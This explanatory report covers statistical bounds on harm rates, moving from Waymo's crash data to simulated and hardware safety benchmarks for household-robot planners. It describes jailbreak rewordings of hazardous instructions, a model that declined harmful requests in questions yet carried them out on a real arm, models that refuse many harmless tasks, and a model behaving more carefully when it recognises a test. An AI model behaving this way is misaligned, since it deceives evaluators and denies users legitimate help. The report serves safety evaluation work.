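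| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of detection) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

According to the study, a few million miles could therefore be enough to bound the injury rate, and the 100 cars could drive that far in about two months. But 3.9 million miles is enough only if the cars injure nobody, and Google's cars had already had two injury crashes in a third of that distance.

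Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known exactly, which makes all these distances too short. Drivers fail to report many crashes, and the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matches today's drivers may not match drivers in ten years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". They recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability, and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

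### Was a fleet of 100 cars a fair assumption?

In December 2025 Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called the 400-year figure "silly" on a mailing list for system safety specialists. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher at City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Nobody has 100,000 driverless cars on the road before that decision is made. Aviation regulators have the same difficulty when they certify a new airliner. Most large airliner types have turned out to have low accident rates, but regulators need to know whether the new one will.

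Waymo's history shows that both men had a point. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars drove only 74,000 miles in Phoenix without a human driver in 2020, the year its public service began there. Even if nobody had been hurt, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of about 40 injury crashes per million miles, some 20 times the rate Waymo now uses for human drivers in Phoenix. Driverless mileage alone therefore could not have justified opening the service.

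Waymo's driverless cars accumulated miles quickly once they were in service. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million by the end of March 2026, and the figures it published in September 2026 total 271.3 million through June. The cars now cover more than 4 million miles a week, roughly ten times as many as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet, so they should have passed 275 million miles in July 2026.

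### What the miles support

Waymo compares its crash rates with an estimate for human drivers in the five areas where it has driven most: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
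| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

In the first row, the published figures imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is 7.75 divided by the miles driven, or 0.029 per million miles. This is less than a seventh of the human benchmark, so chance cannot explain the difference.

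Kalra and Paddock expected that showing a lower injury rate than human drivers would take an impractical number of test miles unless the cars were at least 25% better. Waymo's cars were better by much more than that, so its mileage is enough to show the difference.

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it had none in either city. The Los Angeles result is strong evidence that its cars have fewer such crashes than human drivers, but the Atlanta result is weak evidence because it covers far fewer miles. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 11 such crashes over the same 67 million miles, according to the company's estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). At that average rate, the chance of having none is about 1 in 60,000. In Atlanta, human drivers would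 have had about 1.9 over 8.6 million miles, and the chance of having none is 15%.

### Building a human benchmark

Waymo can't send human drivers along the same routes, so it estimates their crash rate from police records and government figures for miles driven. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026), Waymo safety researcher Kristofer Kusano said the human data are limited to similar types of vehicle on surface streets in the places where Waymo operates. Waymo then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense parts of a city.

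Waymo also raises the human injury rate by almost half to allow for unreported crashes, because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate for all injuries would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

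The comparison must also use the same unit for driverless cars and human drivers. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, this comes to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so it corresponds to the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look nearly twice as dangerous.

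Waymo counts a serious injury only when a police report confirms it, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. With about three confirmed cases, a few missing reports would matter. Two more cases would lower the reduction to about 91%.

### Independent checks and critics

Teoh and colleagues took a different approach to the reporting problem. They took the crash reports that companies operating driverless cars must file with NHTSA, removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, and read the remaining 736 descriptions. They judged that in 22% of these crashes, a reasonable person would or might have reported the crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower.

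The two benchmarks are quite different, especially in San Francisco.

| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Waymo's benchmark | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported injuries explains nearly all of the gap. In San Francisco it explains only a small part, and Waymo's benchmark is still about 3.6 times higher after the same adjustment. This is probably because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars work, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Against their lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, compared with the 90% Waymo reports.

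Waymo's reported rate of all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco was only 35% lower than the human rate. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the small size of this reduction may come from inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but that comparison is based on very little driving.

By its own account, the study's main weakness is perhaps its subjective reading of crash descriptions. It also notes that nobody was in the car in 31 of the 64 crashes. An empty car has no passengers to injure, which lowers the injury rate per mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about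 as much as its injury crashes. This is a reasonable answer, since empty seats alone would not change the airbag figures.

Others object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not make a driverless service "safe". Waymo has compared its cars with an attentive, sober driver in other research, but it cannot turn that comparison into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

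Quartz reported that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, and that critics want more evaluations by people without ties to Waymo. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are probably much safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today".

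Freeways are one example of that limit. Waymo leaves them out of its comparison because it has few miles there, so the 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is not evidence about freeway driving. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a series of incidents, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

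### Why the claim about deaths is still weak

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. The Los Angeles Times counted three fatal crashes involving a Waymo. In San Francisco, a human driver caused a collision of several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, that killed a 27-year-old and a dog. Infobae's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) dates that crash to January 2025. A motorcyclist died in Arizona later that year after hitting a Waymo, and a pedestrian died in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the crashes.

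Leaving these crashes out of the driverless figures alone would bias the comparison, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault.

Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle in a crash. By a rough calculation, human drivers would have had about six involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two, out of three known in total. Its rate was therefore about a third of the human one, but the 95% upper bound is 6.30 divided by the miles, or 2.3 per 100 million, slightly above the human rate. Drivers with the human rate would have two or fewer involvements over that distance about 6% of the time by chance.

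The human rate in this calculation comes from a wider area and earlier years than Waymo's driving, so a better-matched benchmark could move the result either way. Waymo's earlier record was much weaker evidence. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in its first 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only 1.1 on average over that distance, and none about a third of the time.

The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's comparison. If Waymo adds Dallas, it would need about 350 million miles to show a rate below the human one with a total of three fatal crashes, and more with a fourth. At 4 million miles a week, the remaining miles would take only a few months. As with the household robot's test, Waymo would have to decide in advance when to count the crashes.

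Kalra and Paddock were therefore right that test-driving before release could not settle the question of deaths. But their hypothetical fleet turned out to be far too small to show how many miles a company can collect after release.

### From miles to robot hours

The same arithmetic applies to household robots. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles equal about 11 million hours of driving. If each household robot is active for two hours a day, a company would need nearly 15,000 of them to log that many hours in a year.

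| Household robots, two active hours a day | Hours in a year | Best possible 95% bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 73,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 730,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 7.3 million | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

These bounds assume that no robot harms anyone all year and that the company would know if one did. With 100 robots, the bound is more than three times the average rate of recordable injuries at work. The company would need about 360 robots to bring the bound below that average in a year, and about 3,600 to show that the robot adds no more than a tenth to the average worker's risk.

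Shipment figures are a poor measure of exposure. If a company has sold 5,000 robots and each one works two hours a day, they log 3.65 million hours a year, which can support a bound of 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If most of them sit unused and the average is six minutes a day, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, 20 times higher. The company has to publish operating hours before anyone can calculate a harm rate.

Car makers also had an easier target than robot makers will, because driving is more dangerous than most things people do. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ injury crashes per hour, about eight times the average rate of recordable injuries at work. The American road death rate in Kalra and Paddock's study is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at the same speed, 16 times the rate of deaths at work. Showing that a robot is as safe as an ordinary job therefore takes many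 more hours of operation than showing that a car is as safe as an ordinary driver.

Robot makers can collect evidence in service, as Waymo did, but their first customers will bear the risk while the evidence is still thin. Strigini notes that another RAND report favoured adopting driverless cars early to reach a safer future sooner, and that this raises the question of whether it is right to shift risk between today's users and tomorrow's. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their results may not apply to other companies or new places. Waymo's total combines miles driven by many versions of its software, and any robot that receives updates will have the same problem.

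Household robots have no equivalent of the mile. A mile is a similar amount of driving for a Waymo and a human-driven car, and governments estimate how many miles people drive. An hour of robot operation could be spent folding towels in an empty house or cooking with two toddlers underfoot. The empty Waymos illustrate the problem. A robot that works mostly while the family is out will build up harm-free hours quickly, but those hours are poor evidence about how it behaves when people are home.

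Car companies also have to report their crashes, which robot makers don't have to do for injuries in private homes. But calculating a harm rate also takes mileage, which car companies don't have to report. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but without its mileage nobody outside the company can tell whether that is a high number for the distance driven.

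Reporting rules can also change the apparent crash rate. Waymo's reported crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Part of that drop may have occurred because, in June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many trivial incidents.

The human baseline is the hardest part of the driving comparison to reproduce for other robots. State police databases record crashes by place and severity, and airbag deployment indicates severity without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. A comparable baseline for a kitchen robot would be the hourly rate at which people scald, trip or cut one another while doing the same chores in similar homes. Without it, a robot maker can still calculate an upper bound on its own harm rate, but it cannot claim, as Waymo does, that its machine does the job more safely than the people it replaces.

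## What could a clean pass on today's simulated safety suites support?

A robot maker has no fleet in service before its first sale, so its cheapest evidence comes from a *simulated suite*, a fixed collection of test scenarios that runs in a simulator or on recorded scenes and is scored automatically by software. Several research groups have published suites for household robots. These usually test a planner, often a vision-language model (an AI model that takes in pictures and text). The planner is shown a room and picks the next step from a short list such as "open" or "place on top", and the simulator carries it out. A clean pass is therefore evidence about the planner's decisions, but provides very little evidence about whether a real gripper will drop a pan.

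### What the suites contain

Some suites mainly test whether a robot obeys dangerous requests. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 harmless controls in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Most of the hazardous tasks name the dangerous act, such as breaking a vase. Another hundred each describe one danger at four levels of vagueness, from "Causing harm to property" to putting eggs in the microwave and turning it on. The other fifty are longer jobs with a safety requirement, such as cooking a potato on a burner and turning the burner off within two steps. In the hazardous tasks other than these longer jobs, the robot fails if it carries out the request. Either GPT-4 or a check of the simulator's final state determines whether it did.

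*AGENTSAFE* (Liu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) used the same simulator. It has 1,350 hazardous instructions, 30 for each of 45 rooms, divided equally among harming people ("poison the person's drink"), damaging the home and damaging the robot itself. It also has 450 ordinary instructions. Rewording every hazardous instruction with six jailbreak methods, which are techniques for getting past a model's refusals, added another 8,100 and brought the total to 9,900. Reviews therefore give different sizes for the dataset. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) gives 8,100 hazardous instructions, while *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives 9,900 in total.

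Most requests in a real home are innocent, and the danger comes from how the robot carries them out. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts 388 risks into 161 ordinary household scenarios. If the robot is asked to put an apple on a plate and finds that the plate is stained, it must wipe the plate first. Wiping it afterwards counts as unsafe, although the final scene looks the same. For about three-quarters of the risks, the safe action comes after the risky step, such as turning off the stove once the noodles are cooked.

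*SAFERELBENCH* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on dangers that come from how objects are placed. In 248 of its 507 samples, one object is on, inside or too close to another, and the robot is unsafe if it acts before dealing with that arrangement, for example by moving a shelf with something still standing on it. The other 259 samples are controls with other kinds of risk.

*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on still frames from AI-generated videos instead of in a simulator. The team generated the scenes because robots' recorded data rarely include accidents and staging them is dangerous. The suite has 1,092 snapshot items, each with one picture and an instruction, and 540 trajectory items, each with two to eight pictures in order. Together they cover 844 scenes in homes, workplaces, factories and public places. The model being tested must choose whether to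 go ahead, go ahead with precautions, refuse or ask a question. In trajectory items it can also try to recover from a failure or call a human. It must then identify the danger and propose the next action. An item counts as correct only if every applicable part is right, and GPT-5 judges the written parts.

The five suites record broken rules, wrong decisions and completed dangerous requests, not injuries or other harm events of a stated severity. In IS-Bench, a stained plate and a burning stove each count as a violation, and the simulator has no people moving about who might get hurt.

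### The best bound a perfect score could give

If a planner gets all 1,632 EmbodiSafety items right, and each item is an independent draw from the robot's real use, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.18% per item. At that rate, a household robot that does 50 tasks a day could harm somebody about every 11 days. This reading is generous because hazard items are not random draws from a robot's working day.

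The table gives the same calculation for each suite. Its last column compares the bound with a claim of at most one harm per million tasks. At 50 tasks a day, that rate is one harm per home in about 55 years. Supporting the claim takes about 3 million harm-free tasks.

| Suite and what to count | Items | Best possible 95% bound | One harm every (50 tasks a day) | Times above one per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
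| AGENTSAFE, all instructions | 9,900 | 0.030% | 66 days | 300 |
| EmbodiSafety, all items | 1,632 | 0.18% | 11 days | 1,800 |
| AGENTSAFE, hazardous tasks before rewording | 1,350 | 0.22% | 9 days | 2,200 |
| SafeAgentBench, all tasks | 750 | 0.40% | 5 days | 4,000 |
| SafeRelBench, all samples | 507 | 0.59% | 3.4 days | 5,900 |
| IS-Bench, risks | 388 | 0.77% | 2.6 days | 7,700 |
| IS-Bench, scenarios | 161 | 1.8% | 1.1 days | 18,000 |

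AGENTSAFE does best only because it includes seven versions of each hazardous request, and those versions are far from independent. For IS-Bench, a claim about tasks has to be based on the 161 scenarios, because the 388 risks all occur within them. A planner with a perfect score on all five suites would have 12,950 clean items, about 1/230 of the number needed to support the claim.

A perfect score may not be possible. Cui and colleagues asked three further experts to label 320 EmbodiSafety items without seeing the answers. The experts' majority vote matched the official response on 94.0% of the snapshot items and 91.7% of the trajectory items. A planner with a perfect score would have to match the official response even where the experts' majority did not. Errors by the automatic judge, GPT-5, matter less. It passed about 5% of the answers that human experts failed, and correcting for this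 would raise the 0.18% bound to roughly 0.19%.

### How far models are from a perfect score

Most models fail so often that the formula for a failure-free record doesn't apply to them. These are the best published results on each suite's main test.

| Suite | What the score measures | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiSafety, snapshot | Whole decision correct | 56.1% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
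| EmbodiSafety, trajectory | Whole decision correct | 61.5% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| SafeRelBench, 248 spatial samples | Task finished with no violation | 40% | GPT-5.4 |
| IS-Bench, general safety reminder | Task finished with no violation | 42.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| SafeAgentBench, 300 explicit hazardous tasks | Request refused | 10% | GPT-4 |
| AGENTSAFE, instructions to harm people | Request refused | 90% | GLM-4V-9B |

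Some models lose points because they fail to finish the task, so a lost point doesn't always mean the model did something unsafe. Of all the spatial tasks in SafeRelBench, GPT-5.4 completed 73% and completed 40% safely, so in about a third of all runs it completed the task but broke a safety condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same in about 36% of IS-Bench runs.

Instructions help up to a point. When Lu and colleagues told the models to list the dangers before planning, Gemini's safe completion rate rose to 52.5%. When they gave the models the exact safety conditions to meet, GPT-4o reached 67.5%, the best result on the suite, but a robot in a home will not have anyone to write those conditions for it.

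The IS-Bench, SafeAgentBench and AGENTSAFE results come from models of 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but probably not well enough for a clean pass. Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 model, still gets about four in ten EmbodiSafety decisions wrong. In the robot-planning part of *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 finished the task unsafely in 41% of runs.

At these scores, the suites are large enough for their main purpose of comparing models and finding failures, and their size becomes a problem only when a model stops failing. With 1,632 items, a tester can measure a 40% failure rate to within about 2.4 percentage points.

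### Clean records that already exist

The formula does apply to the clean results that a few models have already had on part of a suite. Claude Opus 5.5 never answered "go ahead" to an EmbodiSafety request that it should have refused. The published percentages imply about 357 such requests, so the 95% upper bound on this error rate is 0.84%.

That bound covers only an outright go-ahead to a harmful request. Across all items that called for a safeguard, including a question or a precaution, the same model answered "go ahead" to about 51 of roughly 1,200. It also held back on 49% of the harmless snapshot tasks and 42% of the harmless trajectory tasks. Cui and colleagues trained two small models on safety examples that never wrongly went ahead on a trajectory item, but held back on 72% of the harmless ones. A useless robot that refused every task would also get a clean record.

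Conversely, a robot can pass a safety suite because it is clumsy. GLM-4V-9B, a small open model, carried out none of AGENTSAFE's 450 plainly worded instructions to harm people, which gives an upper bound of 0.66%. With jailbroken wording, it carried out about 16 of 2,700. But it also managed only 21 of the 450 ordinary instructions. It produced valid plans for about 31 of the plainly worded harmful instructions and failed to execute any of them. A maker that kept this planner and improved the part that turns plans into movements could not rely on the clean record, because some of those 31 plans might then work.

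CoELA, a design in which several agents talk to one another, is a similar case in SafeAgentBench. It refused none of the explicit hazardous tasks but completed only 9% to 16% of them, depending on the scoring method, because its agents communicated badly.

Yin and colleagues tried to separate caution from incompetence. They treated an agent's success rate on harmless tasks as its planning ability, θ. For hazardous tasks that the agent did not refuse, they modelled the success rate as θ × (1 − α), where α is the chance that the agent notices the danger and fails on purpose. Refusals and deliberate failures together made up at most about a quarter of the outcomes for any design, and ordinary planning failures were more common. They assumed that the harmless and hazardous tasks were equally hard, and their only support for this was that both kinds took about the same number of steps.

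In SafeRelBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished every control task matched to the "too close" hazards without a violation. If the 259 controls divide evenly into three groups, this group has about 86 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 3.4% on the model's violation rate on these controls. Of the tasks where objects really were too close, the same model finished 53%, and finished only 38% safely.

### Tests on real robots

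Hardware tests avoid doubts about the simulator, but they have far fewer trials. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) write in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that robotics researchers commonly evaluate a learned policy with fewer than 50 rollouts, or complete runs of the policy. Even if none of them causes harm, so few rollouts give only a weak bound on the harm rate.

| Clean rollouts | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Times above one per million |
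|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |

Safety tests on physical arms can be smaller still. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports a test by Grover in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, controlled a small robot arm through 15 hazardous trials. It refused none and completed the harm in four, so the true harm rate could be as high as 51%. In another test, by Sun and Zhang, the same model caused the harmful outcome in all five tasks they tried on a physical arm, with one trial per task.

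Before the arm trials, Grover also showed the model the same starting pictures and asked whether it would carry out each instruction. It declined all 15 hazardous instructions and accepted all 15 harmless ones. From these answers alone, a tester would have concluded with 95% confidence that the chance of its accepting a hazardous request was below 18%. When it controlled the arm, it refused none of the instructions. Fifteen trials are too few to measure this gap, but they show that a clean record on questions does not bound how often the same model will carry out hazardous instructions with an arm. This also weakens the EmbodiSafety result for Claude Opus 5.5, since that suite consists of questions about pictures too.

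### Getting the most from a few rollouts

Vincent and colleagues derived the tightest possible bound from a small number of rollouts. They focus on behaviour cloning, in which a robot learns a task by copying human demonstrations, but their method treats the policy as a black box. For a task with a yes-or-no result, it gives a lower bound on the success rate. The usual Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because the number of successes must be a whole number. They correct this by adding a random number U, between 0 and 1, to the number of successes before calculating the bound.

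Applied to a harm-free record, "success" means a rollout without harm. If all n rollouts are clean, the lower bound p on the harm-free rate solves:

(1 − U) × pⁿ = 0.05

When the random draw U is zero, the method reduces to the ordinary formula, and 50 clean rollouts give an upper bound of 5.8% on the harm rate. When U is 0.5, the bound falls to 4.5%. When U is above 0.95, which happens one time in 20, the bound is zero. Over many uses the method is still wrong only 5% of the time, but two laboratories with identical clean records would publish different bounds, and occasionally one would claim that its robot can never hurt anyone. The ordinary formula is the better choice for a safety claim, and a typical draw saves at most about a quarter of the rollouts.

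The method is more useful for comparing policies and planning tests. Vincent and colleagues define tightness as the average amount by which the bound falls short of the true success rate, in the worst case. Their software calculates the confidence level, the tightness or the number of rollouts from the other two, so a team can find out before testing how many rollouts it needs.

For results on a scale, such as a reward or a distance, the team bounds the whole distribution. A safety tester could apply this to the peak contact force in every rollout instead of recording a yes or no, but fixing a force limit in advance gives a tighter bound. If 50 rollouts all stay under the limit, the tester can claim that at most 5.8% of future rollouts will exceed it. With the same 50 rollouts, the textbook version of the whole-distribution bound allows up to 17% of future rollouts to be worse than the worst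 one observed, and the team's version is only slightly tighter.

The team checked the method in simulation on five manipulation tasks after changing the colours of objects or surroundings. For each task it calculated 100 bounds, each from 40 rollouts. The success-rate bounds held 90 to 97 times out of 100, close to the intended 95. Recolouring a can and the floor greatly reduced one policy's performance, while recolouring a cube barely reduced another's. The team could not explain why some changes mattered and others did not.

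On real hardware, the team tested a policy trained to pour ice from a red cup into a sink with nothing else on the table. With only non-red objects added to the table, it succeeded in 38 of 50 rollouts, which gives a lower bound of 64% on the success rate. With another red object in view, it succeeded in 4 of 50, and the bound fell to 3.5%.

These bounds depend on the same conditions as any clean record. Vincent and colleagues warn that even the light changing between rollouts as the sun sets can violate those conditions in a robot laboratory. If a company had tested its ice-pouring robot only on tables without a second red object, its 64% bound would have been valid for those tables but would not have applied to a kitchen with two red cups.

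## When do thousands of runs count as only a few independent trials?

If 9,900 independent runs cause no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is 0.03%. The AGENTSAFE suite has 9,900 instructions but only 45 simulated rooms. A planner that handles one request safely in a room will probably handle a similar request there safely too, so the second safe run adds less evidence than the first. The more alike the runs in a room are, the less evidence each additional run adds.

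### Why runs in one suite resemble one another

Variants of a scenario take much less work to produce than new scenarios. A program can fill in a template such as "put the X in the Y" hundreds of times, but someone has to furnish each new room and think up its hazards. The 220 instructions for each AGENTSAFE room all involve the same furniture, camera views and simulated physics. If the planner mistakes the hob for a worktop in one run, it will probably do so whenever an instruction involves that hob.

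Repeating the same instruction can add even less evidence. If the language model always picks its most probable answer and the simulator always starts from the same seed (the number that fixes its random choices), the second run repeats the first exactly and adds no evidence. A new seed might move a cup by a few centimetres, which affects how a gripper must move but rarely affects a planner's choice between "open" and "pick up".

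Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found that harmful chatbot requests in two collections were more than three times as similar to one another as to questions from real users.

Testers also have to be clear about what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic. The company tried 328 harmful prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Four out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful because the card doesn't give that count. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled responses were bad, so responses to the same prompt were related. A company that runs each robot scenario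 five times should publish how many runs were harmful and in which scenarios.

### Forty-five scenarios with 220 variants each

The *correlation within a scenario*, written ρ, measures how much one variant's outcome reveals about the others. If p is the harm rate over all runs, and c is the harm rate among the other variants of a scenario in which one variant has already caused harm, then:

ρ = (c − p) / (1 − p)

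If the variants of a scenario are independent, c equals p and ρ is 0. If they always have the same outcome, c and ρ are both 1. For a robot with a harm rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.1, once one variant of a scenario causes harm, each of the others has about an 11% chance of causing harm too.

The *beta-binomial model* turns ρ into a bound. It gives every scenario its own harm rate, which varies from scenario to scenario according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Within a scenario, the variants are independent once that rate is fixed. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that all m variants of a scenario are clean is:

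(1 − p) × (1 − ps/(s + 1)) × (1 − ps/(s + 2)) × … × (1 − ps/(s + m − 1))

Each bracket is the chance that the next variant is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. When ρ is 0.1, s is 9, and the probability of harm is p for the first variant, 0.9p for the second, 0.5p for the tenth and only 0.04p for the 220th. After 219 clean variants the scenario is probably safe, so the next run is almost certain to be clean.

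These fractions add up to about 30, so the scenario is worth about 30 independent trials. The 45 scenarios together are worth about 1,330, which is the *effective number of trials*, and 3 divided by 1,330 is 0.22%. The table gives the results for other correlations when all 9,900 runs are clean.

| Correlation within a scenario (ρ) | Independent trials per scenario | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
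|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 9,900 | 0.030% |
| 0.01 | 116 | 5,200 | 0.057% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1,330 | 0.22% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 270 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 6.4% |

The bound in the bottom row is more than 200 times the one in the top row, although the runs are the same. For a household robot that does 50 tasks a day, the top bound is equivalent to one harm every 66 days and the bottom bound to about three a day.

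At a correlation of 0.1 in this model, adding scenarios lowers the bound more than adding variants. Doubling the variants to 440 per scenario lowers it only from 0.22% to 0.19%, while doubling the scenarios to 90 halves it to 0.11%. Spreading the original 9,900 runs across 990 scenarios with 10 variants each lowers it to 0.043%.

### Why the survey formula is only a rough guide

Survey statisticians have a quicker correction for related answers, such as those from people in the same household. They divide the sample size by the *design effect*:

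1 + (m − 1) × ρ

In Kaur's two examples, the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 with 10 prompts per template and 3.4 with 25, which cuts the effective sample size to less than a third of the nominal size. With 220 variants and the same correlation, the design effect is 22.9. Dividing 9,900 trials by 22.9 leaves 432 effective trials and a bound of 0.69%, three times the beta-binomial figure.

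The design effect describes the variance of an estimated percentage, but the bound depends on the chance of seeing no harm in any run. Different patterns of harm can have the same correlation and still give different chances that no run causes harm.

Suppose about 6.4% of possible scenarios are dangerous, and the robot causes harm in about 11% of the variants of each dangerous scenario and none of the others. The correlation between variants of the same scenario is then 0.1, and the overall harm rate is 0.68%. A dangerous scenario would produce about 23 harms in 220 variants, so the suite would have no harms only if it included no dangerous scenario, which has a 5% chance. No other pattern with this correlation allows a higher harm rate after a clean record, so the bound from the design effect is close to the worst case here. Under the beta-binomial model, a scenario with any harm has about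 eight harms on average, and the same clean record gives an upper bound of only 0.22%.

Kaur therefore calls the design effect a first-order heuristic when no failures are observed. She recommends publishing both the exact bound for the nominal number of runs and a bound from a model of the correlation, such as the beta-binomial. She advises against putting the reduced sample size into the exact formula, which needs a whole number of independent trials.

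Anyone who uses the beta-binomial figure also assumes that a beta distribution describes how danger varies between scenarios. A failure-free record can't test that assumption, so a cautious company would quote 0.68% next to 0.22%.

### Faults that every scenario shares

Both corrections assume that the 45 scenarios are independent, but they aren't entirely. AGENTSAFE applies the same six jailbreak methods in every scenario, so a planner vulnerable to one of them may fail in all 45. Every run also uses the same simulator and policy.

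Banks have a similar problem with very safe borrowers. These borrowers may go years without a default, but a recession can make many of them default together. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, calculated how much this shared risk raises the upper bound on the default rate. For 300 borrowers without a default, the 95% upper bound is 0.99% if defaults are independent, the same as for 300 failure-free robot tasks. The bound rises to 2.78% if the state of the economy affects all the borrowers, which is about what 106 independent borrowers without a default would give.

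For this figure, Pluto and Tasche assumed a 12% correlation between the values of borrowers' assets, the lowest value for company loans in the Basel II banking rules. The resulting correlation between defaults is only one or two percent. It has a large effect because it applies to every pair of borrowers, and because a good year can pass without defaults even when the average default rate is high. The effect grows with the confidence level. Correlation raises the bound from 0.23% to 0.37% at 50% confidence, and from 2.28% to 9.84% at 99.9%.

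Runs in the same simulator share its errors. If the simulated floors have too much grip, every run on a wet floor is safer than it would be in a real home. More runs don't correct this, just as data on more borrowers from the same good year doesn't show how loans perform in a bad one. Passing two suites doesn't necessarily help either. SafeAgentBench, by Yin and colleagues, uses the same simulator as AGENTSAFE, so any error in it affects both results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* describes robot safety suites in general as concentrated in household simulators.

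The policy can also make runs dependent. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully throughout. Kaur argues that if all of a model's results follow from one such choice, no number of runs can reveal more about its safety than that choice does.

### A mix of situations that differs from use

Even independent runs can be poor evidence if the robot meets a different mix of situations in use than in testing. Kaur points out that a failure-free test on one mix does not bound the harm rate on another without some assumption that links them.

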